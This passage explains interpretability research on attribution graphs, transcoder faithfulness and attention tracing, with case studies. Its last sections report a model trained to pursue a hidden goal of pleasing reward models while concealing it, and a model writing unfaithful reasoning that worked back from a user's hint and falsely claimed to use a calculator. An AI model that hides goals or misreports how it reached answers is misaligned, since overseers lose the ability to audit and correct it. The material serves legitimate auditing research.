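where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. If two features are never active together, the product is zero. Many more of the connections then made sense. But this correction also hides a feature that reliably suppresses another, because the two will rarely be active at the same time. For now, the method works best on single prompts, or on narrow tasks such as addition where researchers can check every input.

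### Why the graph is a hypothesis

Every edge in an attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Error terms force that model to give exactly the same output as the original on the prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Even a very poor transcoder would match perfectly, with error nodes supplying nearly all of the values it was meant to reconstruct.

Even a transcoder with no error could produce a graph with the wrong route. In the two-number network from earlier, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ equal $z$, and the output is $3h_1$. A transcoder trained to imitate the last step could learn to compute $3h_2$ instead. Its output would be correct on every input, so the graph would need no error term, but it would have an edge from $h_2$ to the output and none from $h_1$. Setting $h_2$ to zero in the original network would reveal the mistake, since the output wouldn't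 change.

Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how similarly the two models respond to such changes. Because the responses can differ, Lindsey and colleagues ran the inhibition and swapping experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The output changed as expected from the graph, which supports the main two-step route on the Dallas prompt. However, the experiments tested whole supernodes, and most of the graph's individual edges remain untested.

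### Open tools

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't repeat the Dallas experiments on it, but they can run the same method on open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users test their findings by setting features to new values. It supports models including Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 (up to 27 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its default pruning thresholds are also 80% and 98%.

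Most of these models have only single-layer transcoders available, but cross-layer transcoders exist for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B. Users can build graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a free cloud computer, or without installing anything on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. People had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released a separate library called Attribute.

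According to the review, these reimplementations reproduced many of the original findings and generally produced sensible graphs, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some of the features. The mechanisms researchers have found in the small public models tend to be simpler than those in Haiku.

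## Whether a traced route is the model's own

Since a local replacement model matches the original's output on its own prompt by construction, researchers have to disturb both models in the same way and compare what follows to find out whether they also work alike. Let $h$ be the internal activity at some layer and $\delta$ a change to it. If $f(h)$ is the later activity in the original model and $g(h)$ the later activity in the local replacement model, then $g$ is *mechanistically faithful* to the degree that

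$$g(h + \delta) - g(h) \approx f(h + \delta) - f(h)$$

When $\delta$ is zero, both sides are zero. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, a simple function that matches a more complicated one at a single point. For example, the line $2x - 1$ touches the curve $x^2$ at $x = 1$. At $x = 1.1$ the line is at 1.20 and the curve at 1.21, but at $x = 3$ they are at 5 and 9. An unfaithful transcoder can be worse, since it may be wrong even for small changes.

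Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee coverage, since every edge in a graph might be correct while error nodes still account for most of the computation. A step can also be faithful without being necessary. If several mechanisms contribute in parallel, each can be a real part of the route even though the model would give the same answer without it.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs in the original model with *constrained patching*, the method behind the Dallas experiments. It avoids double counting the effects of features that write to many layers. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and that in the original model layer 3 was partly responding to layer 2. If a researcher adds the feature's vectors at both layers during a run, the addition at layer 2 already changes layer 3, and the addition at layer 3 makes the same change again. Constrained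 patching prevents this by fixing the altered MLP outputs in advance, up to a chosen *intervention layer*. The researchers also keep the attention patterns from the undisturbed run.

Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the score of a word. When the researchers inhibit A, B's activation falls. As with the Dallas features, this direct effect is nearly automatic. Ameisen and colleagues say that they get it "for free" and that the real question is whether C's activation and the word's score also fall.

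The choice of intervention layer determines what the experiment can show. With A at layer 1, B at layer 3 and the intervention layer at 5, B's activity falls, but much of the effect of that drop never reaches C, because the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 are already fixed. If the intervention layer is 2 instead, the model can respond to the change in B, but the experiment leaves out whatever A writes to layers 3 and above.

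Lindsey and colleagues give two possible reasons when C does not follow. Mechanisms missing from the graph may have overwhelmed a real effect, or the indirect step may not exist in the original model. Only the second is unfaithfulness, and a single failed experiment may not be enough to tell which occurred.

The published tests are also lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole supernodes, check only whether the effects go in the right direction, and report the intervention layer that gives the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues did at least fix their labels and groupings before measuring anything. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used a stricter procedure in *DifFRACT*, which applied transcoder tracing to image generators. In ten of their experiments, annotators compared images without knowing which one came from the altered run. They also found that altering features chosen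 from a graph destroyed the pictured object less often than altering an equal budget of features chosen because they were active together with the target.

### What the faithfulness figures measure

The best-known figures come from quite different experiments, and only some of them concern faithfulness.

| Measure | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same likeliest next token with all MLPs replaced | Largest transcoder for the 18-layer model | 50% |
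| Replacement score, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders | Example graphs for one prompt | 0.61 and 0.37 |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 20 prompts | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity between the two models' responses, one layer after the change | Perturbations in the 18-layer model | about 0.8 |
| "Satisfying insight" from the graph | Prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried | about a quarter |

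The 50% figure is for the replacement model without its error terms, so a mistake at any layer can make the output wrong. The test set is also harder than ordinary text because it contains only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, the figure measures only how often the outputs match, and even 100% wouldn't show that the two models computed them the same way.

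The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features, not error nodes. The two values in the table come from graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". On a more lenient measure, the share of the important nodes' input that does not come from error nodes, the two kinds of transcoder were almost equal (0.80 and 0.78). Path length probably explains much of the difference in their replacement scores. If a fifth of every node's input comes from error nodes, about 64% of the influence survives two steps back ($0.8^2$), but only 41% survives four ($0.8^4$). Cross-layer transcoders also scored higher on average over a larger set of prompts. But a transcoder can improve its replacement score by skipping steps that the model takes, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more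 faithful graph.

Ameisen and colleagues obtained the correlation of 0.72 by ablating every feature in the graphs and recording how much the activity of later features changed. Few pairs of features had a strong connection in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. But each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the direct effects had to agree with the graph. The comparison also used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graph correctly distinguished excitation from inhibition.

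Cosine similarity is the most direct measure of faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same change to both models, subtracted each model's undisturbed run, and compared the two differences. One layer later, the differences had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37°) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so at this layer the replacement model gets the size of the response roughly right, and most of its error is in the direction.

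The errors compound over more layers. Directions gradually diverge, and sizes can become completely wrong, possibly because the local replacement model freezes the normalisation that would otherwise damp large changes. Larger dictionaries did not help, and if anything were slightly less faithful. The researchers also froze attention in the original model for this comparison, so both models lack any response that depends on a change in attention. A claim about features a few layers apart is therefore more credible than one that relies on a long chain of features. The Dallas interventions could still succeed because they tested large effects on the output, which a graph can predict correctly even if many of its finer details are wrong.

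The researchers roughly estimate that they learned something from a quarter of their graphs, and they chose their published cases from among these successes. The estimate does not measure how many graphs are faithful.

### Why attention went where it did

Some graphs fail because they leave out the interesting part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied from that position, because the method freezes attention.

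Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score depends on two positions, the *query*, which does the reading, and the *key*, which it might read from. Before softmax turns the scores into weights, the score is

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j)$$

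where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. On the right, each vector has become a sum of features with directions $v$ and with activations $a_i$ at the query and $b_j$ at the key. Bias and error terms make up the rest. Each term in the sum, called a *query-key attribution*, says how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The method also computes *head loadings*, which give each head's share of an edge in the graph.

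On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, two groups of attention heads are mainly responsible for the model repeating "Sally". One group attends from the first "Sally" to the title before it and marks the token as the name of an aunt or uncle. The other attends from the second "Aunt" to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copies "Sally". Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on the attention of between 3% and 10% of the heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". When the researchers froze the remaining heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads compensate when some stop attending.

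The method also partly explains how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B. The query-key attributions indicate that the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the model is about to give a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them at another option changed the model's answer. It remains unclear how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

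Kamath and colleagues used the new method to study how a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. Instead, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' query input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The features on "banana" looked much the same in both cases, so a graph without the heads could not have shown where the difference arose.

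These explanations also have limits. For this version of the method, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may be specific to the prompt. Positions also compete for attention, and explaining a high score at one position doesn't explain why the others received less.

A head's role on one prompt can also be misleading. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head previously linked to multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts it responded to most strongly. The head seems to retrieve whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including the sentiment of a text or the words of a speaker in a dialogue. Attributions on single examples suggested that another head links the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999. When the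 researchers tried the years one by one, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They say nobody yet knows how to break attention layers into simple units the way transcoders do for MLPs.

### Error nodes and features that are not there

Error nodes can hide a route completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind.

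A larger dictionary leaves less to the error nodes, but its features also tend to be more specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a general "say during" feature should be, but found none. Grouping related features by hand into a supernode fixes this for a single prompt, but different prompts may need different features in the group, which makes it harder to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

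The graphs also include only active features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and familiar names suppress them. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, these features don't appear in the graph because they are inactive, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works well if the researcher can think of the right comparison, but it loses one advantage of tracing over probing, which is that researchers can use tracing to find hypotheses nobody had thought of.

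### When a transcoder skips a step

Missing nodes are at least visible as gaps. A more serious problem is a graph that looks complete but shows the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network whose steps the researchers had set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each $+1$ for true or $-1$ for false, and computes

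$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs. The second layer reads those results and checks whether both are true.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure for sparsity, none of its second-layer features were active. It had learned a lookup table, with one first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. Each feature wrote the XOR results into the first layer's output and the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph built from these features shows no second step, even though cutting the connection between the layers in the original network destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer,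 recovered both steps.

The sparsity penalty explains why training favours the lookup table. On an input that makes the expression true, computing the expression from its XORs takes two active features for the XORs and a third that combines them, while the lookup table needs only one. Giving that one feature a second vector, so that it can write to another layer, adds little to the penalty, which depends on the length of all the feature's vectors joined together. Two vectors of length 1 therefore count as $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, whereas two separate features would count as 2. For $N$ layers, the totals are $\sqrt{N}$ and $N$. Because the tanh function levels off, the extra vectors add even less to the penalty.

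A lookup table grows quickly, which limits how often this can happen. With ten XORs instead of two, it would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ features for the true cases alone. But transcoders for language models have millions of features, and it may well be worth giving each common phrase its own table entry.

The evidence from language models is preliminary. Gemma 2 2B completes a line of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, features for words about selling combine with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. In the cross-layer graph, the route runs almost directly from the words of the licence to the output, as if the model had memorised the text. The verb features also respond to an invented licence, and suppressing them changes the model's output, so the cross-layer graph probably omits something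 real. But nobody knows the true route, and the model could also be relying on memorisation.

Ameisen and colleagues saw a milder version of this themselves. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph did not show this mutual reinforcement.

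This bias makes the Texas step in the Dallas result more credible, because the graph included it even though the training penalty favours skipping it. The swaps also confirmed that the step matters. The direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" is more doubtful, because it is the kind of shortcut that a cross-layer transcoder might create, and it has not yet been tested on its own. One possible remedy is to penalise a feature's vectors at each layer separately, so that writing to $N$ layers carries a penalty of $N$. Another is to let features write only to the next few layers.

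### Several explanations that fit equally well

The hand-built network had one true route, and the transcoder missed it. For a trained network, it is less clear that the usual tests would single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this the problem of *identifiability*, a term from statistics. They trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network computed a single XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

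The first step was to look for parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. Many could, and there were several consistent ways to match the neurons in each part to logical operations.

Then they worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to its location. XOR can be computed as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which have different intermediate steps. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher takes the value of an intermediate step from a run on another input, inserts it into both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether their outputs agree. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which they agree. Swapping Texas for California was a test of this kind, in which the two-step algorithm predicted "Sacramento". In the XOR network, two incompatible algorithms each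 scored 100% at several locations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network perfectly matches every algorithm in an interchange test if the test's *alignment map* can be any invertible function. An alignment map is a rule for finding the algorithm's variables in the network's activity. Most researchers use linear maps, which amount to choosing directions. The result holds roughly because the hidden activity still distinguishes all the inputs, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variable, make the swap, and select whatever activity leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on an interchange test for the John and Mary task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

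Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to show the same problem in probing, where a large probe could memorise random tags. Restricting the map to linear functions solves it, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that the model encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. But they report that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity required seems to reflect something about the model.

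The theorem does not apply directly to circuit tracing, because nobody fits transcoder features to an algorithm chosen in advance, and the features write fixed directions into the residual stream. But the findings of Méloux and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because two transcoders that imitate the same layers can produce different graphs.

One reply is that having several explanations is normal. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as machines moving between a finite number of states, without using circuits. Such a description and a circuit can both be right, because they simplify the network in different ways. But Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply and compared only explanations of the same kind for the same behaviour.

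They offer a more practical reply themselves, that an explanation may only need to predict what the network does or allow someone to control it. If two accounts agree on every test, choosing between them may not matter. This seems right for many engineering purposes, but someone who wants to know whether a model calculated an answer or remembered it is asking about the route itself. They also discuss stricter criteria, and a framework in which an explanation has to pass several kinds of test.

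More tests sometimes help, as ablation did in the two-number network. An XOR network has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. Language models allow far more experiments, but also far more candidate explanations. A claim about a traced route is safest when it specifies which alternative the evidence rules out. The Dallas swaps, for example, rule out a purely memorised link, but they do not rule out every other way of combining a place with a request for its capital.

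### Tracing without transcoders

One way to avoid doubts about the transcoder is to leave it out. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced routes through the model's own MLP neurons, which researchers had largely dismissed as too numerous and too mixed in meaning. Earlier attempts had used the MLP's output, but they used the neurons' activations inside the MLP, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's contribution more accurately than before, using one backward pass through a linearised copy of the model.

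They evaluated circuits in the original Llama 3.1 8B by keeping the selected neurons and setting all the others to their averages:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logits between the right and wrong form of a verb, and "none" means that every neuron is set to its average value. "Faithfulness" in this formula means that the circuit reproduces the output without the rest of the MLP neurons. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1 on choosing between forms such as "is" and "are". When the circuit was built from connections between neurons instead, it needed about 100,000 edges to score above 0.8, far too many for a person to read.

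Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas study in the chat version of the same model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

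The two-step route is less likely to be a product of the transcoder because a different model and different units gave similar results. However, the researchers knew which groups to look for and set aside more than 200 neurons, which weakens this evidence. The steering results are better evidence because they come from the original model.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) starts from attention instead. Its method, ACC++, identifies which earlier components caused a head to attend from one position to another. It splits the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions and treats each combination of a component and a direction as a possible signal. It then removes the strongest signals one by one until the head's attention to the attended position falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges, and the procedure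 repeats for the heads that sent them. Because ACC++ recalculates the attention weights over all positions, it accounts for competition between positions, which query-key attributions leave out. It requires a single run of the model, with no second prompt and no transcoder.

The resulting circuits are fairly small. For the John and Mary task in Gemma 2 2B, they averaged 87 components and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. The signals are only partly readable. A language model generated a description of each signal, and a judge model checked it against new examples. The descriptions did significantly better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Passing this test shows that a description has some relation to the signal, but not that it is accurate.

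Tracing prompts one at a time also revealed differences that averaging over a task would hide. GPT-2 small uses different circuits depending on the order of the names. When the second name is the right answer, a name mover head receives a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". When the first name is right, the same head relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. In Pythia 160M, the circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence. Even one small model may therefore have no single circuit for the task.

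Franco and colleagues also traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B. In their account, an MLP at the end of the sentence causes a head to look for geographic associations, and the head then carries "Austin" over from the "Dallas" token. They describe no separate Texas step. Gemma may solve the problem differently from Haiku and Llama. But ACC++ does not trace what causes an MLP to write a signal, so the trace would not show it if Gemma's MLPs went from Dallas to Texas to Austin at the "Dallas" token.

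## What tracing has shown about representations in use

Lindsey and colleagues also traced cases where the steps are harder to guess than the Texas step in the Dallas graph. Five of these bear on whether a readable representation matters for an answer. All five are successes selected from the minority of prompts where the graphs were informative. The researchers call them existence proofs because they can show that a mechanism operated on particular prompts, but not how common it is. As in the Dallas tests, "inhibiting" a feature generally means setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity.

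### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a description of a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. It was asked which one other symptom to check for. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The word "preeclampsia" never appears in the prompt, but the prompt activated several features that respond to that word, or to discussions of the condition, in other texts.

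A probe trained on case descriptions could probably also have read "preeclampsia" from the model's activity, but it might have detected the pregnancy and blood pressure rather than a diagnosis, since the prompt states both and they largely predict the label. Asking the model would have been easier than training a probe. After answering, Haiku wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, but an explanation given after the answer could be a rationalisation.

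The graph also shows that features for the patient's condition activate the preeclampsia features, which then activate features for further symptoms of preeclampsia, including the two most likely answers. Pregnancy contributes most to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contribute little. The graph includes features for a competing diagnosis that doesn't appear in the answer, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which were active at the same time.

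When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This supports the claim that the original answer depended on a diagnosis of preeclampsia that the model had not stated. The new answer is better evidence than a drop in the original answer's probability alone, because general damage to the model could cause such a drop but would be unlikely to produce a symptom of the alternative diagnosis. Inhibiting the gallbladder features as well would test whether they produced the new answer.

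A similar prompt gave a less clear result than this textbook case. It describes a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. That question is a good way to distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Features for both conditions were active, but the coronary features received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

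### Two routes to 95

Researchers can check an arithmetic feature on every input in a small range. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They found two main kinds of path. In one, features that roughly represent the two numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these point to 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

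Between the digits and the sum there is a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table. The arithmetic of a single feature explains why a step of this kind is needed. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, $f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

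If a feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which do not add up to 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, but a later feature can do it by combining table entries.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Inhibiting the features for either final digit suppressed the last-digit path and left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, while inhibiting the low-precision features did the reverse. When the researchers inhibited "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they inhibited "ends in 9", it answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92, because 6 and 6 make 12. The experiments therefore support the separation of the two paths more strongly than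 any rule for predicting the exact digit.

Probes at the equals sign could probably have read the last digit of the sum, its rough size, and whether the sum requires carrying a one. The carrying result would have been misleading, because the graph has no step that carries. Each table entry implies a carry or no carry, so a linear probe could detect carrying by adding up the entries whose digits total ten or more.

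When asked how it got its answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "95" in that conversation and found the same features as for the short prompt. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. Someone who combined the model's explanation with a successful probe for carrying would have had two pieces of evidence for a method that the model doesn't seem to use.

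The table entries may be partly a product of the transcoder. Other researchers have found numbers arranged along a helix in models' internal activity, and describe addition as a trigonometric operation on that helix. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in their part of the joint review from several organisations, warn that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, since the helix also supports separate calculations at different precisions.

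The model also uses the "6 and 9" feature outside arithmetic problems. The feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model can get 1995 by adding 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. They found this reuse by looking through other texts that activated the feature, since a graph for one sum couldn't have shown it.

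### Knowing a name and knowing an answer

Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although the name is invented. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, it responds with an apology that it can't find such a person. The graphs suggest that declining is the default in chat. Features for the chat format directly activate "can't answer" features, and a generic feature for first names helps to activate "unknown name" features, which also promote declining. For Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name and a known answer suppress both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.

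A probe could probably tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando and others had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and had steered models with them. The graphs also show whether a model answers by default unless something unfamiliar stops it, or declines by default unless something familiar permits an answer. A probe for familiarity would be equally accurate in either case.

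The interventions supported some of this account.

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | The model names a sport, seemingly at random |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | It sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | It does not decline |
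| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | It invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | It eventually declines |

The Jordan result in the third row is the clearest failure. In the graph, "unknown name" features promote declining, but activating them wasn't enough to make the model decline, possibly because the features for Jordan were still active and kept suppressing "can't answer". The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity before anything interesting happened. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. As with the strongest Dallas swaps, such large changes may also work through routes that the model rarely uses.

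The last two rows come from an attempt to explain a mistake the model makes without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked about Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question. The model seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer. "Knows the answer" is therefore too strong a label for these features, since they can be active when the model doesn't know it.

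### Worked out, or worked back

Models often write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Researchers call this reasoning *unfaithful* when it misdescribes how the model reached that answer. (This is separate from mechanistic faithfulness, which concerns replacement models.) Lindsey and colleagues compared written steps that look alike but have different origins.

In one problem, Haiku needs the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it using the square root of 64, which is 8, as its text implies. In another, it needs to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't easily calculate the cosine. The user says they worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku writes 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, that number comes from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so Haiku has divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as the cosine.

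It is hard to tell from the written step whether the model used the hint. The cosine of 23,423 (in radians) is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place, and someone checking the arithmetic would have found no error. A probe wouldn't have settled the question either, because the hint is in the prompt and a probe might well detect it even if the model didn't use it.

Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and inhibiting the features for the result of the division made answers beginning with 8 less likely. In a simpler test, the researchers changed the user's suggested answer without intervening on the model's internals. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, the model still got 8, though its text showed some second-guessing. This test shows that the cosine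 answer depends on the hint, but the graph is needed to show that the model uses the hint in a division that its written reasoning never mentions.

When given no hint to work towards, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph for that answer contained no sign of a real calculation, but this is weak evidence that none took place. The researchers point out that the model might, for instance, favour digits that are common in cosines. The graph for the hinted problem also doesn't show why the model attended to the hint, because the method freezes attention. The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, so this was easier than auditing reasoning of unknown origin.

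### A hidden goal that is active in every chat

The fifth case best illustrates why finding a representation doesn't show when it matters. Marks and others had earlier trained a language model to have a hidden goal. During training, a second network called a *reward model* usually scores a language model's replies. Reward models can be biased, giving higher scores to replies with some irrelevant property. Marks and others trained their language model on documents about a fictional study that listed many such biases. They then trained it to act on some of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and penalised it for mentioning the biases.

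The researchers also tested the model on biases they had not trained it to act on. For example, according to the documents, reward models prefer poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. The model began to write these "meta-poems" more often. It also became more likely to act on new biases described only in the prompt. This suggests that it learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models, not just a set of separate habits.

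Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using the documents about the fictional study and other ordinary text, but no chats. One feature responded almost exclusively to text about the study or the biases in it. They then tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements on varied subjects. It was active in all 100 when they were in chat format, but in only one, a request for a poem about Paris, when they were not. Five related features, whose meaning was less clear, were active in 19% to 100% of the chats and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

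Suppose an auditor had instead trained a probe to recognise discussion of these biases in documents. If the probe read the same direction, it would have fired in every chat, including those where the model behaved normally. The auditor might reasonably have concluded that the probe was broken or was just detecting the chat format. Even an auditor who trusted the probe could not have used the fact that it fired to tell which replies the goal affected, although the strength of the signal might have helped.

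A signal can be constant and still be necessary. Let $g$ be 1 whenever the bias representation is active, let $p$ be 1 when the user asks for a poem, and let a later feature that adds something to the end of a reply have the activity

$$a = \max(0,\; g + p - 1)$$

In chats, $g$ is always 1, so $a$ equals $p$. The extra ending appears only after poems and seems to depend only on the request. Setting $g$ to 0 makes $a$ zero even when $p$ is 1. Observing chats alone can't reveal this effect, because $g$ never changes there.

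The graphs for the model's biased replies resemble this example. Lindsey and colleagues traced three of them.

**The meta-poem.** A user asks for a one-line poem, and the model adds a rhyme about the pleasure of writing it. It did this about 85% of the time. The researchers traced "And", the first word of the extra verse. The bias features received most of their input from features for the chat format and for AI. Together with features for poetry, they activated features for adding something to a text that seems finished. When the researchers inhibited the bias features, the probability of continuing with a meta-poem fell from about 48% to 12%. (The 48% presumably counts particular continuations at that point, which would explain why it is lower than 85%.)

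When a user asked for top law schools, the model gave an ordinary list and then added a reminder to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime. Promoting 9-1-1 in legal contexts was another bias the model had never been trained to act on. Of 50 continuations sampled from the end of the list, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and another 56% encouraged the user to vote, a bias from the model's training. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

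In a graph for a single word, the bias features and features for law together activated features for phrases such as "by the way", for reporting emergencies, and for voting. The same bias features therefore contributed to both a trained habit and an untrained one, as we would expect if the model had a general tendency to please reward models.

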